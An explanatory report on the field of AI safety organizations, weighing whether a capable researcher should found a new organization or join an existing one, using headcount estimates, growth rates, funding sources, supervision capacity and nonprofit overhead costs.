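# Whether to Found a New AI Safety Organization or Join an Existing One

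## What is the choice, and what does the field look like?

AI safety is the field that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some people in the field worry most about criminals or states using AI to build weapons or attack computer systems, and others about AI systems escaping human control. The field grew slowly until about 2020 and has grown quickly since. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, have their own safety teams. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Universities, government institutes and AI safety organizations also do safety work. AI safety organizations are non-profit or commercial bodies whose main work is reducing serious harm from advanced AI.

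Most AI safety organizations are small, and more start up every year. People disagree about whether this helps the field. The disagreement matters in practice to anyone who wants to do this work and could lead a team, because they could either start an organization or apply to an existing one.

### The four options

Founding an organization means setting up a new body with its own money, staff and agenda (a research programme built around a central idea of what to study and why it would help). Joining a non-profit means taking a post in a body that already has these. Joining a safety team at a frontier AI company means doing similar work inside the firm that builds the models, using its computers and reporting to its managers. The remaining option is to start a team under an existing body, such as a university or an established charity, which employs the staff and handles the administration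 while the team runs its own project.

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do without human help, is a well-known example of the last option. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, it grew out of evaluation work at an older non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and the team announced in September 2023 that it would become independent.

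Hobbhahn (2023), in *There should be more AI safety orgs*, recommends that founders begin with a trial. Two to five people work together for half a year on independent funding to find out whether they make a good team and have a good agenda, then either make the group permanent or disband. (Marius Hobbhahn wrote this shortly after founding Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.) The first year also involves a good deal of administration. The founder writes proposals to funders, then registers a legal entity or finds a fiscal sponsor, which is an established charity that legally hosts a project, receives its grants and does its paperwork for a fee. The founder then has to handle contracts, payroll and the first hires, and apply for the next grant well before the first runs out. The staff time and money spent on this administration are the organization's overhead.

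Hobbhahn also wanted funders to offer groups of up to five people a "starter package" of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for the first year, covering salary, computing, food, office and equipment. A group of five would therefore need $0.5 million to $1.5 million, at 2023 prices.

Someone who joins an existing organization avoids most of the administration but has to be hired first. In late 2025 MATS, a fellowship that trains people for AI safety work under a mentor for some weeks or months, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It concluded that organizations hire very selectively because they have too few senior researchers to supervise juniors. A new hire has a salary, a manager and colleagues from the start, and spends the year on a project within someone else's agenda. A person who could lead a team can apply for a senior post. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek,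 2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, lists research managers and heads of operations among the hardest posts to fill.

### What the organizations do, and how large they are

*Map of AI Safety v2*, from the directory AISafety.com, sorts its listings into 16 categories, including empirical research, governance, forecasting, career support and newsletters. Five broad kinds of work cover most of what a founder or applicant would consider. The staff numbers in the table come from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), which listed the field's organizations in September 2025 and estimated the full-time-equivalent staff at each.

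| Kind of work | What people do | Examples, with estimated staff |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Study how to make AI systems do what people intend, and what goes on inside them | Redwood Research (10), FAR (15), Goodfire (29) |
| Evaluation | Test what a model can do and how it behaves when it could cause harm | Apollo Research (19), METR (31), UK AI Security Institute (50 technical staff) |
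| Policy | Research and advise on laws, standards and company rules | SaferAI (14), Center for Security and Emerging Technology (20), Centre for the Governance of AI (40) |
| Training | Run fellowships, courses and short research events for newcomers | MATS (20), Apart Research (30) |
| Advocacy | Campaign among the public and legislators | ControlAI (10), Pause AI (20) |

McAleese estimated a total of about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work at 67 active organizations, and about 500 in non-technical work at 49. His estimate for 2022 was 400 for both combined.

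The typical AI safety organization is much smaller than the well-known ones. In McAleese's list, the median technical entry has five people and the median non-technical entry has eight. The five largest technical entries (the UK institute, Anthropic's safety staff, METR, Google DeepMind's safety staff and Apart Research) account for about 30% of all the technical staff he counted. About a third of the technical entries are university research groups, company safety teams, government bodies and a lone professor. Excluding these leaves about 45 independent technical organizations, the kind a founder would set up.

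The growth curves McAleese fitted to his data imply that the number of technical organizations grows by 24% a year and their staff by 21%. For non-technical work he gives about 30% for both, but this figure is looser because he fitted a straight line, which has no constant percentage rate. One more year at these rates would bring the field to nearly 1,400 people and about 140 organizations in September 2026. This projection could be wrong, as his 2022 curve was when it predicted 484 technical staff for 2025, a fifth below the 604 he found.

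McAleese's 2025 count is a rough estimate. Zurek, writing in spring 2026, still named a 2023 estimate by Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, as the latest of high quality. McAleese found organizations with Google and an AI search tool, then estimated their staff from their websites. Anyone can check his count line by line, and readers who did so found weak spots. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley replied that his centre had about 18 technical staff on safety, not the 10 listed, and that the method misses Chinese groups and the many academics who work on safety without using the label. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge said that perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people listed there did relevant work.

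A second attempt had similar problems. In spring 2026 a contractor spent several weeks mapping the whole field for MATS, which planned to publish the results as a formal report, and described the difficulties in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026). One funder held senior positions at four organizations, so adding up each organization's staff would count him four times. Many websites had been built in a weekend, with a mission statement and a contact address, and not updated since. The two mappings also conflict in places. McAleese gives the China AI Safety and Development Association ten staff, whereas the contractor describes it as a network of experts and institutes with no staff.

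Headcounts are least certain for the frontier AI companies. When they declined to give figures, the columnist Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a business-intelligence firm, to estimate them from LinkedIn profiles and other public pages. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported the result in March 2026. Glass.ai found 373 people in safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. McAleese counts 105 at the first three and none at xAI. At least some of the gap comes from definitions, because Glass.ai also included security work, temporary fellows and outsiders who report bugs for a reward. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low, but none offered another.

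Using Glass.ai's number for these companies would add roughly 270 people to McAleese's total. A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is therefore between 1,000 and 2,000 people, excluding academics who work on safety but call it something else. The public data do not support a much narrower range.

The number of new organizations is even less certain. Zurek estimates that founders start "low tens" a year but says that no solid data support the figure. McAleese's founding dates offer a rough check. With duplicates removed, his two lists contain 16 organizations founded in 2022, 16 in 2023 and 25 in 2024, including university groups and government offices. These counts agree with Zurek's estimate, but the true number of attempts is probably higher because a list compiled in 2025 will tend to miss groups that closed within a year or two.

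Geography narrows the choice further. A person can make a well-paid career of AI safety in San Francisco, Washington or London, but independent work in China has almost no funding, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*. Even Washington had only a handful of advocacy organizations working on AI safety policy in mid-2026, according to Leicht's *The Flood*.

### Fellowships, incubators and funders

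Most newcomers enter through a training fellowship. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* compares projects from MATS, the best known, with those from SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, more than McAleese's count of everyone employed in the field, though some of these programmes are short or remote. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS reports that 10% of its pre-2025 participants went on to start an AI safety organization, and Apollo Research came out of the programme.

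Incubators take people who already want to found something and help them with the early steps. Zurek names Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab, the Constellation Incubator, Halcyon Futures and BlueDot, and says getting into one usually takes a reputation in the field, which people mostly earn as researchers.

Zurek estimates that Coefficient Giving, a foundation until recently called Open Philanthropy, probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety. Its main donor is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The foundation also funds career advice. Late in 2026, Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours urged her listeners to move into AI safety. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, she disclosed that the foundation was one of her employer's biggest funders and also funded some of the groups she was recommending.

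The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the smaller sources, distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Zvi (2025), who helped choose its grants, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he found more good applications that year than the fund could support. That shortage of money may ease. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, counts the OpenAI Foundation and employees of frontier AI companies among the field's main funders, and Anthropic's stock market listing in autumn 2026 gave many of its employees shares they could sell.

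Zurek cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, that only 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers, and that together they give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A new organization needs the attention of at least one of them, unless it sells a product or finds a private donor.

### The dispute

The argument over small organizations began in June 2023, when Ozzie Gooen, who runs a small research non-profit, argued against having many of them because of cost and divided staff. In September 2023, Hobbhahn called for more small organizations. He admitted that his piece was "certainly biased" because he had just founded one, and said that joining is normally wiser. In November 2025, Ryan Kidd argued that the field gives founders too little credit. Kidd is co-executive director of MATS and lists a board seat at Catalyze Impact and an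 advisory post at Halcyon Futures among his other roles, so he has a stake in the supply of founders.

The 2026 talent reviews from MATS and Zurek added interviews and a wide reading of what organizations had published about hiring. They are less independent of the earlier argument than they look. Zurek had been in the field for four months when writing the review, and warns that it relies heavily on Kidd and MATS outside the section on grantmaking.

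## Does the field need more organizations to use its people and money?

In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn argues that AI safety employers turn away many applicants who could do useful work, and that existing organizations cannot grow fast enough to hire them, so people need to start new ones. This conclusion assumes that whatever holds back existing organizations does not also hold back new ones. He defends this premise less directly.

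### How many capable people go unused

Hobbhahn guessed that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places. The low figure counts people who could contribute within a month of starting work. The high figure adds those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He said he had no solid method. He based his guess on applications to an early hiring round at Apollo Research, which he thought could staff "a handful of new orgs", on the people MATS and the frontier AI companies had rejected, and on conversations with others who were hiring. He kept the underlying numbers private. As a founder who reads applications, Hobbhahn knows the pool of candidates better than most people do, but he also has a reason to think it is large.

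He thought the visible applicants were only part of the supply. Many employees of ordinary technology companies worry about AI and would accept a job at an AI safety organization, but they would not live on individual research grants, especially if they have a family.

Competition for places has since become much harsher. According to Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage of the application. An acceptance rate reflects how many people want a place, but it is weak evidence of how many could do the work.

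McAleese's growth rates imply that the field adds about 280 jobs a year, while Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellowship graduates in 2026. That is seven to nine graduates for each new job, which is within Hobbhahn's range. The ratio exaggerates the gap because some people attend several fellowships, some go back to a degree, and jobs also open when staff leave.

Other evidence points to a smaller gap, at least for the strongest candidates. Hobbhahn thought that in a healthy field at least half of MATS participants would find work straight after the programme, and in 2023 he thought the field was nowhere near that. MATS now reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety. The figure doesn't show how quickly they found work, and Zurek suspects that MATS places its people better than most programmes. Still, it suggests that any large surplus consists mainly of graduates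 from other programmes and people the fellowships reject.

Zurek also found that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. The admission standard limits how many people those programmes take, so adding places would not increase admissions unless the standard fell.

People disagree about whether the standard is sensible. Some told Hobbhahn that a few exceptional researchers produce most of the value and already have jobs, so the rejected applicants hardly matter. He replied that nobody can reliably identify the exceptional ones in advance, and that they achieve more with a team around them. Zurek's account of selection supports his first point. A few fellowships receive thousands of applications per round, their reviewers can spend very little time on each, and even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well. Some rejected applicants must therefore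 be as good as some accepted ones, although nobody knows how many.

The surplus does not extend to every kind of work. Zurek reports anecdotally that openings for generalists, who run programmes and keep organizations going, often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations.

### How fast the field would have to grow

To estimate how many people the field needed, Hobbhahn compared it with two American projects. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people, and the Apollo moon programme about 400,000. He estimated that 100 to 500 people worked full-time on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) in 2023, so matching those projects would take roughly a thousandfold increase. The exact multiple ranges from 260 to 4,000, depending on which figures are compared.

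The deadline came from forecasts of that time. Ajeya Cotra, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), had given 2040 as her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A thousandfold increase in 15 years requires tenfold growth every five years. Hobbhahn expected such AI by 2033 or earlier and wanted the first hundredfold increase within three to five years, so he aimed for tenfold growth every two years. He thought a handful of existing organizations could deliver tenfold growth every four years, but that the faster pace would probably require new ones.

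Kidd later set his own target of making the field 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. The table shows these targets as yearly rates alongside measured growth.

| Pace | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn's preferred pace | 216% | 2 years |
| What he thought existing organizations could manage | 78% | 4 years |
| Thousandfold by Cotra's 2040 median | 58% | 5 years |
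| Kidd's target | 33% to 78% | 4 to 8 years |
| Whole field, 2022 to 2025, from McAleese's headcounts | 40% | 7 years |
| Researchers whom MATS places in the field | 25% | 10 years |
| Technical staff, McAleese's fitted curve | 21% | 12 years |

Hobbhahn called this part of his argument fairly speculative, and the thousandfold figure deserves little weight. Both historical projects employed many construction and factory workers, so their totals are a poor guide to how many researchers a scientific problem needs. The gap between the targets and the measured growth deserves more weight. Even with dozens of new organizations, the field has grown more slowly than Hobbhahn thought existing organizations could manage alone.

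McAleese's fitted curves imply that the field adds about 16 technical organizations and 126 technical staff in a year. If each new organization starts with three to five people, they account for 48 to 80 of the added staff. That leaves roughly one new person, on average, for each of the 67 organizations already in his count. If the fitted curves are reliable, this supports Hobbhahn's claim that existing organizations grow slowly, but it doesn't explain why.

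### Why existing organizations do not simply hire more

One reader of Hobbhahn's post guessed that most people who could found an organization could also be middle or senior managers in an existing one, and would probably do more good there. The reader added that companies of different sizes tend to grow by similar percentages, so large ones usually add more people. At 21% annual growth, METR, which has 31 staff, would add six or seven people in a year, while an organization of five would add one.

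Hobbhahn answered that it depends on how much managing the person would get to do, whether their agenda fits the employer's, and how fast the field must grow. He also thought that at the current pace of hiring, a founder could build a team faster than a manager inside an existing organization. The reader asked why, since evidence from ordinary companies suggests the opposite. That evidence leaves out an organization's first year, when it grows from nobody to perhaps five people, nearly as many as METR would add. But for the person deciding, the useful comparison is between those five people and the number METR could hire only because it had gained another manager.

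Magdalena Wache, another commenter, used to think that expanding existing organizations was better, but changed her mind after talking to people at several of them, who found growth harder than she had assumed. A bigger organization is harder to manage, reduces administrative work less than expected, and takes longer to change direction. If one of its projects gets a bad reputation, the others suffer too. She saw the same pressure in industry, where companies would rather have their staff work longer hours than hire more people. Her account rests on a few conversations, but these difficulties could explain why a well-funded organization might stop growing while good applicants are still waiting. A new organization avoids most of them while it stays small.

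Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made a sharper objection under Kidd's post. He wrote that anyone who only wants to grow the field should join a large employer such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or FAR, because these "can consume tons of talent". He doesn't recommend this, because he thinks growth at many of these employers would do harm. He wants more people to found organizations too, provided they have their own well-developed view of the problem. Kidd replied that a great founder would expand the field at least as much by starting a research organization or training programme as by joining one of these employers. He gave no figures, and he had opened the post by calling it "a lot of hot takes" with less evidence than he would like.

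### Who supervises the newcomers

The need to supervise junior researchers limits new organizations as much as old ones. In 2023, people were already telling Hobbhahn that mentorship was the real shortage. He answered that many capable mentors worked at big companies where they supervised few newcomers, and that fairly junior people could learn to mentor quickly. He knew many people who had never led research but who he thought could run an agenda for three to ten staff, starting by replicating other groups' work and developing their own ideas later. New organizations would give both the mentors at big companies and these less experienced people a place to practise mentoring.

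The 2026 evidence emphasizes a shortage of senior people. The managers MATS interviewed wanted people who could work without much supervision. Zurek reports that research by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, confirmed the need for senior people, and that recent progress in AI is moving demand further away from juniors. Hobbhahn wrote in 2023 that he had stopped worrying about operations once Apollo Research began hiring, because many good people were looking for such work. Senior operations posts are harder to fill, and Zurek adds that an organization without a head of operations may be unable to hire several researchers. A founder who needs one capable generalist for a team of five may still find many good candidates, as Hobbhahn did.

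MATS reports that it accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% of those who applied for its winter 2026 programme, and that mentor applications are growing by 50% a year. Plenty of people are evidently willing to mentor, but employers describe a shortage of people willing to manage employees for years, which is a much larger commitment than guiding a fellow for a few months.

Fellowship applications are growing faster than the number of researchers MATS places, which grows by 25% a year. Kidd concludes that growth is limited mainly by a shortage of training programmes and founders. But the figures would be the same if the main shortage were of managers at existing organizations, or of money to pay them.

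What this means for one person depends on where they and their senior colleagues would otherwise work:

net new places = juniors whom the new team supervises − juniors whom its senior members would have supervised elsewhere

A new organization can increase or reduce the number of juniors the field can supervise, depending on what its founder and senior staff would otherwise have done. As an invented example, suppose a full-time research manager can supervise four juniors, and a founder who spends half the week running the organization can supervise two. The founder recruits a senior researcher who supervised three juniors at another organization and supervises three at the new one. The new team has five juniors, but the recruit's old employer has lost supervision for three. If the founder would otherwise have been a researcher with nobody to manage, the field gains 5 − 3 = 2 places. If the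 founder would otherwise have managed four people at an existing organization, the field loses two places (5 − 3 − 4 = −2). Both results improve if the old employer can promote someone to replace the recruit.

By this reasoning, an experienced research manager creates the most places for newcomers by joining a non-profit that has money and good applicants but nobody to supervise them. The first thing to ask such an employer is whether the job comes with a team. At a frontier AI company, the manager may have excellent colleagues and computing resources but few newcomers to train, if Hobbhahn is right about how companies use their senior staff. Leading a team hosted by a university or charity leaves more time for supervision than running a separate organization.

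The case for founding is stronger for someone who can lead but whom existing organizations would hire only as an individual researcher. It is stronger still if the co-founders come from outside the field, because the field then loses no supervision. Zurek points out that a good research manager need not be a great researcher, so people who have managed technical teams elsewhere could add to the supply of research managers.

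None of this establishes that the field lacks founders. Kidd argues that it does, because researchers get higher pay, more status and better access to offices and advisers, so potential founders choose research. Zurek agrees that leading an organization often brings little extra reward for the risk. But Zurek searched for evidence of a founder shortage and found only anecdotes and reasoning from vague information, and knew of no incubator that had reported a lack of promising applicants. Zurek guesses that the field could use more founders, though it might already have enough and give them too little support.

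### Whether money will outrun organizations

Hobbhahn wrote when money was short, after the November 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major backer of the field. Cotra replied under the post that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety, including on new organizations, but did not have enough staff to evaluate all the plausible proposals. She was the only person there who worked mainly on grants for technical research. She added that Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for funding a person to start an organization than for funding the same person's training or research, because seed grants to young and inexperienced founders often led to complications.

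The sums have since become much larger. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* valued at $112 billion at the listing price. In October, before the listing, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) had used a lower share price. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, held assets worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, mostly a stake of about 26% in the company. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times, takes that figure from a tax filing.

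Very little of this had reached anyone by early December 2026. The Anthropic entries below come mainly from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), and those on the OpenAI Foundation's recent grants from *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report.

| Source of money | Nominal value | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion | Granted about $41 million in 2025; approved $1 billion over the latest eight months and paid out several hundred million |
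| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion | Pledge not legally binding; recipients, amounts and dates undecided; sale restrictions last up to a year |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Company has contributed the shares but announced no timetable for giving |
| Anthropic's employees | $23 billion pledged, with about $53 billion in company matching | Many employees cannot sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |

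The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. *From Carnegie to Claude*, in The New Indian Express, explains that, unlike a private foundation, the fund doesn't have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction and can hold the money indefinitely before any charity receives it.

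Nobody has said how much will go to AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation's three initial priority programmes include medical research and AI resilience, which supports technical ways to reduce AI's risks. Anthropic's own commitments in 2026 include $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at non-profits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area. Its commitment closest to AI safety is $40 million in political spending for Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

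Even a tenth of the founders' pledge, spent on AI safety over ten years, would supply about $1.1 billion a year, while all the field's grantmakers together now give out hundreds of millions. At Hobbhahn's upper figure of $300,000 per person per year, that would pay for about 3,700 people, roughly two to four times the field's likely size in late 2026. The prediction that money will grow faster than organizations can use it is therefore plausible, but it depends on pledges that the donors can still withdraw.

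Only 30 to 60 people do the grantmaking, so the field may run short of grantmakers before it runs short of organizations. Hazell reported that Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled in about a year. Its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, and he judged the impact per dollar to be about the same. Hazell was judging his former employer, but his account suggests that good projects had been waiting for grantmakers to review their applications. Longview Philanthropy, another funder, went from 4 to 10 grantmakers in a year, and Zurek guesses that teams could not grow much faster without losing quality.

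A shortage of grantmakers means that a good proposal may face less competition for money than its author fears, but also that grantmakers have little time to assess it. A new organization asking for $1 million can take as long to assess as an established one asking for $10 million. Coefficient Giving's technical team had three grant investigators at the end of 2025, or one for about every $47 million it gave that year. An investigator who gave only $1 million grants would have to approve almost one a week to spend as much. Grantmakers under that pressure have good reason to favor large grants to organizations they already know. Hobbhahn's standard starter package would help, because funders could approve small first-year grants on fixed terms with less investigation.

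Charities outside AI safety were also cautious. KSL found that non-profits were not counting on an immediate windfall, and Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, said that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". One forum reader, discussing the Anthropic money before the listing, recalled that people had quit their jobs to start AI safety organizations when FTX's money appeared. Within months FTX's money was gone, more people were competing for the remaining funding, and funders had raised their standards. A founder who starts in early 2027 should have a budget that works without the new donors.

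### Whether fast growth lowers quality

If places and money do become plentiful, the field will have to choose among many more applicants. An influential 2022 memo argued against building a mass movement for AI safety because it would dilute the field's quality. Kidd says he does not really understand this worry. He argues that programmes can keep high standards for research grants and later-stage training, forums can moderate weak posts, and funders can cut back if growth goes wrong. He adds that most smart people work outside AI safety, so growth need not lower the field's average quality.

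Habryka thinks filters stop working under this kind of pressure. Rejected people who believe they deserve a place start to treat the field as an opponent, learn what the selectors look for and present themselves accordingly, which makes every test less informative. He compares grant applications to a used-car market in which buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones. He sees the same pressure in elite universities, where people push for easier admission and higher grades. He also warns that some rejected groups may try to damage the field's judgment to get in.

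Kidd replied that he had helped select people at MATS, a London research hub and the funding platform Manifund, and had felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower standards. He said the bar at MATS had risen with every programme for four years. Habryka found this astonishing. He thought the median participant had become worse over the last few programmes, and that half of recent participants could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd called the claim about half of participants incorrect, and cited falling acceptance rates and rising mentor ratings, job placements and coding test scores. He suggested that Habryka was noticing a move from theoretical to experimental research, in which participants spend more time on machine-learning experiments and less on strategy.

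Habryka pointed out that the acceptance rates cannot settle this, because an attractive programme that people were trying to game would also reject a growing share of applicants. Kidd agreed, and said he had not meant them as proof. The mentor ratings could help if they were broken down to compare the same mentors' ratings over several years, since an overall rise could come from new mentors who want only machine-learning skill. Kidd had no such breakdown ready. Both may be right, since participants may have become better at running experiments and less interested in why the experiments matter.

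They also disagree about the effects of encouraging young people to found something. Habryka expects many of them to end up selling AI companies simulated tasks for training their models, which he thinks probably makes matters worse. Kidd knew of two such start-ups with roots in AI safety, compared with about 150 organizations that promote safety. Habryka answered that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such start-ups would appear within one or two years. He also offered to bet on how good the organizations Kidd admired would look to trusted third parties in five years.

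Another critic accused MATS of replacing mentors who worked on the hard problems of alignment with others whose problems were easy and useless. More generally, the critic argued that founders and trainers can easily overestimate their multiplying effect, because their recruits tend to drift towards easier work. This applies to existing organizations too, but a founder has more control over the direction of the work and nobody above them to notice the drift.

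Because selection is noisy, strangers will find it harder to judge prospective founders. Habryka wants founders to publish their thinking, or to spend a substantial period under a mentor with good judgment, before they ask for support. Kidd does not think founders must publish original research, but he too wants them to write up their plans for others to criticize.

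## What does a separate organization cost in overhead and divided staff?

The paperwork for founding an organization is quick and fairly cheap. Running one costs much more, because every small organization needs its own administration and its staff cannot easily move to another when priorities change.

### What a new organization has to set up

Most of the published figures come from the United States, where a charity registers as a corporation in one state and then applies to the federal tax authority, the IRS, for 501(c)(3) status. This status exempts it from income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. In *How to start a 501(c)3 nonprofit as quickly as possible*, Rowe draws on several charities he started and several dozen applications he watched. He thinks a founder can get from an idea to a tax-exempt charity with staff on the payroll in about 40 days. To do this, the founder needs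 a donor who will withdraw an offer unless the IRS decides by a certain date, and even then only about 60% of requests for a fast decision succeed in the time asked. Otherwise the status takes 8 to 10 months.

A new charity can hire people and receive most grants while it waits for tax-exempt status. Private foundations and donor-advised funds may find it harder to give during that time, which matters to a founder who hopes for money from Anthropic's employees.

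The founder of a charity called High Impact Alliance spent 10 to 12 hours and $825 on both steps, according to *My experience starting a 501c3*. Firms that sell help to founders give higher figures. Wiss, an accounting firm, says in *Nonprofit Startup Costs* (2026) that founders who budget only for the $600 IRS fee typically underestimate launch costs by a factor of three to five, which implies a total of $1,800 to $3,000. Inc Authority, which sells registration services, estimates in *How Much Does It Cost to Start a Nonprofit?* that a non-profit with staff, an office or operations in several states costs $5,300 to $19,850 to start. The times in the table are Rowe's, and the costs of lawyers, insurance and accounting are Inc Authority's.

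| Task | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Register a corporation | 2 days | $220 at High Impact Alliance |
| Obtain tax-exempt status | 30 days at best, usually 8 to 10 months | $600 fee |
| Hire a lawyer for registration and bylaws | Varies | $1,000 to $3,000 or more |
| Open a bank account | 2 days | Little or nothing |
| Set up payroll | 2 weeks | A monthly fee to the provider |
| Arrange health insurance | 30 days | Depends heavily on the state |
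| Insure the organization and its directors | 1 month | $500 to $2,000 or more in the first year |
| Set up accounts | 1 day | $500 to $1,500 in the first year |

Many of these tasks can be done at the same time. Even $19,850 is only 4% of the smallest first-year budget that Hobbhahn suggested for a group of five.

Founders' accounts differ more on how much time overhead takes. Gooen (2023), in *Downsides of Small Organizations in EA*, says he spent months choosing accountants and setting up payments for QURI, his two-person research non-profit. The founder of Formation Research, in *I started an AI safety research org and think these 7 things*, spent only about 5% of working time on legal and administrative matters. BlueDot and Impact Ops, a firm that handles operations for non-profits, did much of the rest of that work. The founder still needed about nine months of full-time work to make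 solid progress.

Some of this work has become easier since Gooen wrote. Astera's *How to start a nonprofit* (2025) announced a free playbook by Impact Ops, with templates for budgets, incorporation papers and a staff handbook. Impact Ops' *Lessons learned from two years supporting high impact* describes efficiency gains from serving many similar clients, so small organizations can share some overhead without merging.

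Hiring is harder to share. In *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team*, Draganov and Robertson (2026) describe recruiting seven researchers for a new team inside Arcadia Impact, a London organization. They paid 50 applicants about $200 each to write a research proposal in four hours, or about $10,000 in total. Draganov also lost a lot of time on leads, some more useful than others. He shares the test only in private, because it would be a poor measure of applicants who had months to prepare. A new organization can copy a staff handbook from the internet, but it has to write much of its own hiring process.

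Security is also hard for a small group to copy from a template. A group that tests unreleased AI models has to keep them secure from its first day, and in a group of six, one person may have to do this alongside research. Fundraising also falls on the founder, and Gooen says funders take 2 to 6 months to answer an application.

An operations consultant with 12 years' experience in other sectors, but little in AI safety, warns in *What new AI safety orgs get wrong about operations in year one* that the founding researcher often ends up doing the operations work at the expense of research. The consultant advises hiring someone early to own operations, and stands to benefit if founders do so. Impact Ops advertised for a US operations specialist at $80,000 to $95,000. At those rates, one and a half administrators cost $120,000 to $142,500 a year in salary alone, many times the cost of registration.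 *The phases of the nonprofit lifecycle*, by an adviser to non-profits, lists payroll, insurance and sponsorship fees among the costs founders leave out of their budgets.

### Ten organizations of six, or one of sixty

Suppose, as an invented example, that ten organizations have six people each, and each spends one and a half people's time on administration. Together they use 15 of their 60 people, which leaves 45 for research. A single organization of 60 with six administrators and six managers has 48 left for research, about 7% more.

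The comparison is sensitive to its assumptions. The table changes one at a time.

| Assumption | People used by ten organizations of six | People used by one organization of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 15 | 12 |
| Each small organization needs only one administrator | 10 | 12 |
| Each small organization needs two administrators | 20 | 12 |
| Each small organization's founder also spends half the week supervising | 20 | 12 |
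| Each manager in the large organization supervises five researchers, not eight | 15 | 15 |
| Researchers in the large organization lose 2.5 hours of a 40-hour week to meetings and approvals | 15 | 15 |

The small organizations use fewer people once each needs fewer than 1.2 people for administration. Coordination also matters because it grows faster than headcount. Six people form 15 possible pairs, so ten separate teams of six form 150, but 60 people in one organization form 1,770. Managers and regular meetings replace most of those conversations, but the meetings take time from research. If 48 researchers each spend 2.5 hours a week in meetings, the total is equal to the work of three full-time people, which is the large organization's entire staffing advantage.

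Both starting figures for administration fit a simple rule:

administrators = 1 + staff ÷ 12

Every organization needs one administrator just to exist, and one more for every 12 staff. Under this rule, doubling an organization from 6 to 12 people cuts the share of staff in administration from 25% to 17%, while doubling it from 30 to 60 only cuts the share from 12% to 10%. Most of the savings come from getting past the smallest sizes. Six people who found an organization need one and a half administrators, while the same six joining an existing one add half an administrator's work and some work for its managers.

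Real charities show a similar curve. Kähler and Sargeant (2002) found in *The size effect in the administration costs of charities* that administration's share of spending follows an inverse function of size. The share falls steeply at first and then flattens, as it does when a fixed cost is spread over a growing budget.

However, the invented figures may overstate the penalty for being small. Among 10,754 non-profits in the New York area, larger ones had administrative shares 15% to 50% lower than smaller ones (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2016). If the organization of 60 spends 10% on administration, that gap puts the small ones at about 12% to 20%, or 7 to 12 people in total instead of 15. *Overhead and the Role of the Nonprofit Board*, a summary of the same study by the accounting firm Schneider Downs, gives a median administrative share of 12.8%, with only a quarter of the non-profits reaching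 19%. These are shares of spending, not of staff, and a research group of six may be smaller than most of the non-profits in the sample. Administrative shares also varied much more among organizations of the same size than between large and small ones.

SCVO's *Small is beautiful?* cites a study of 1,196 Dutch fundraising charities that found no economies of scale in administration. Small charities spent €8 to raise €100, while large ones spent €15. In New York, the cost of raising a dollar did not depend on a charity's size.

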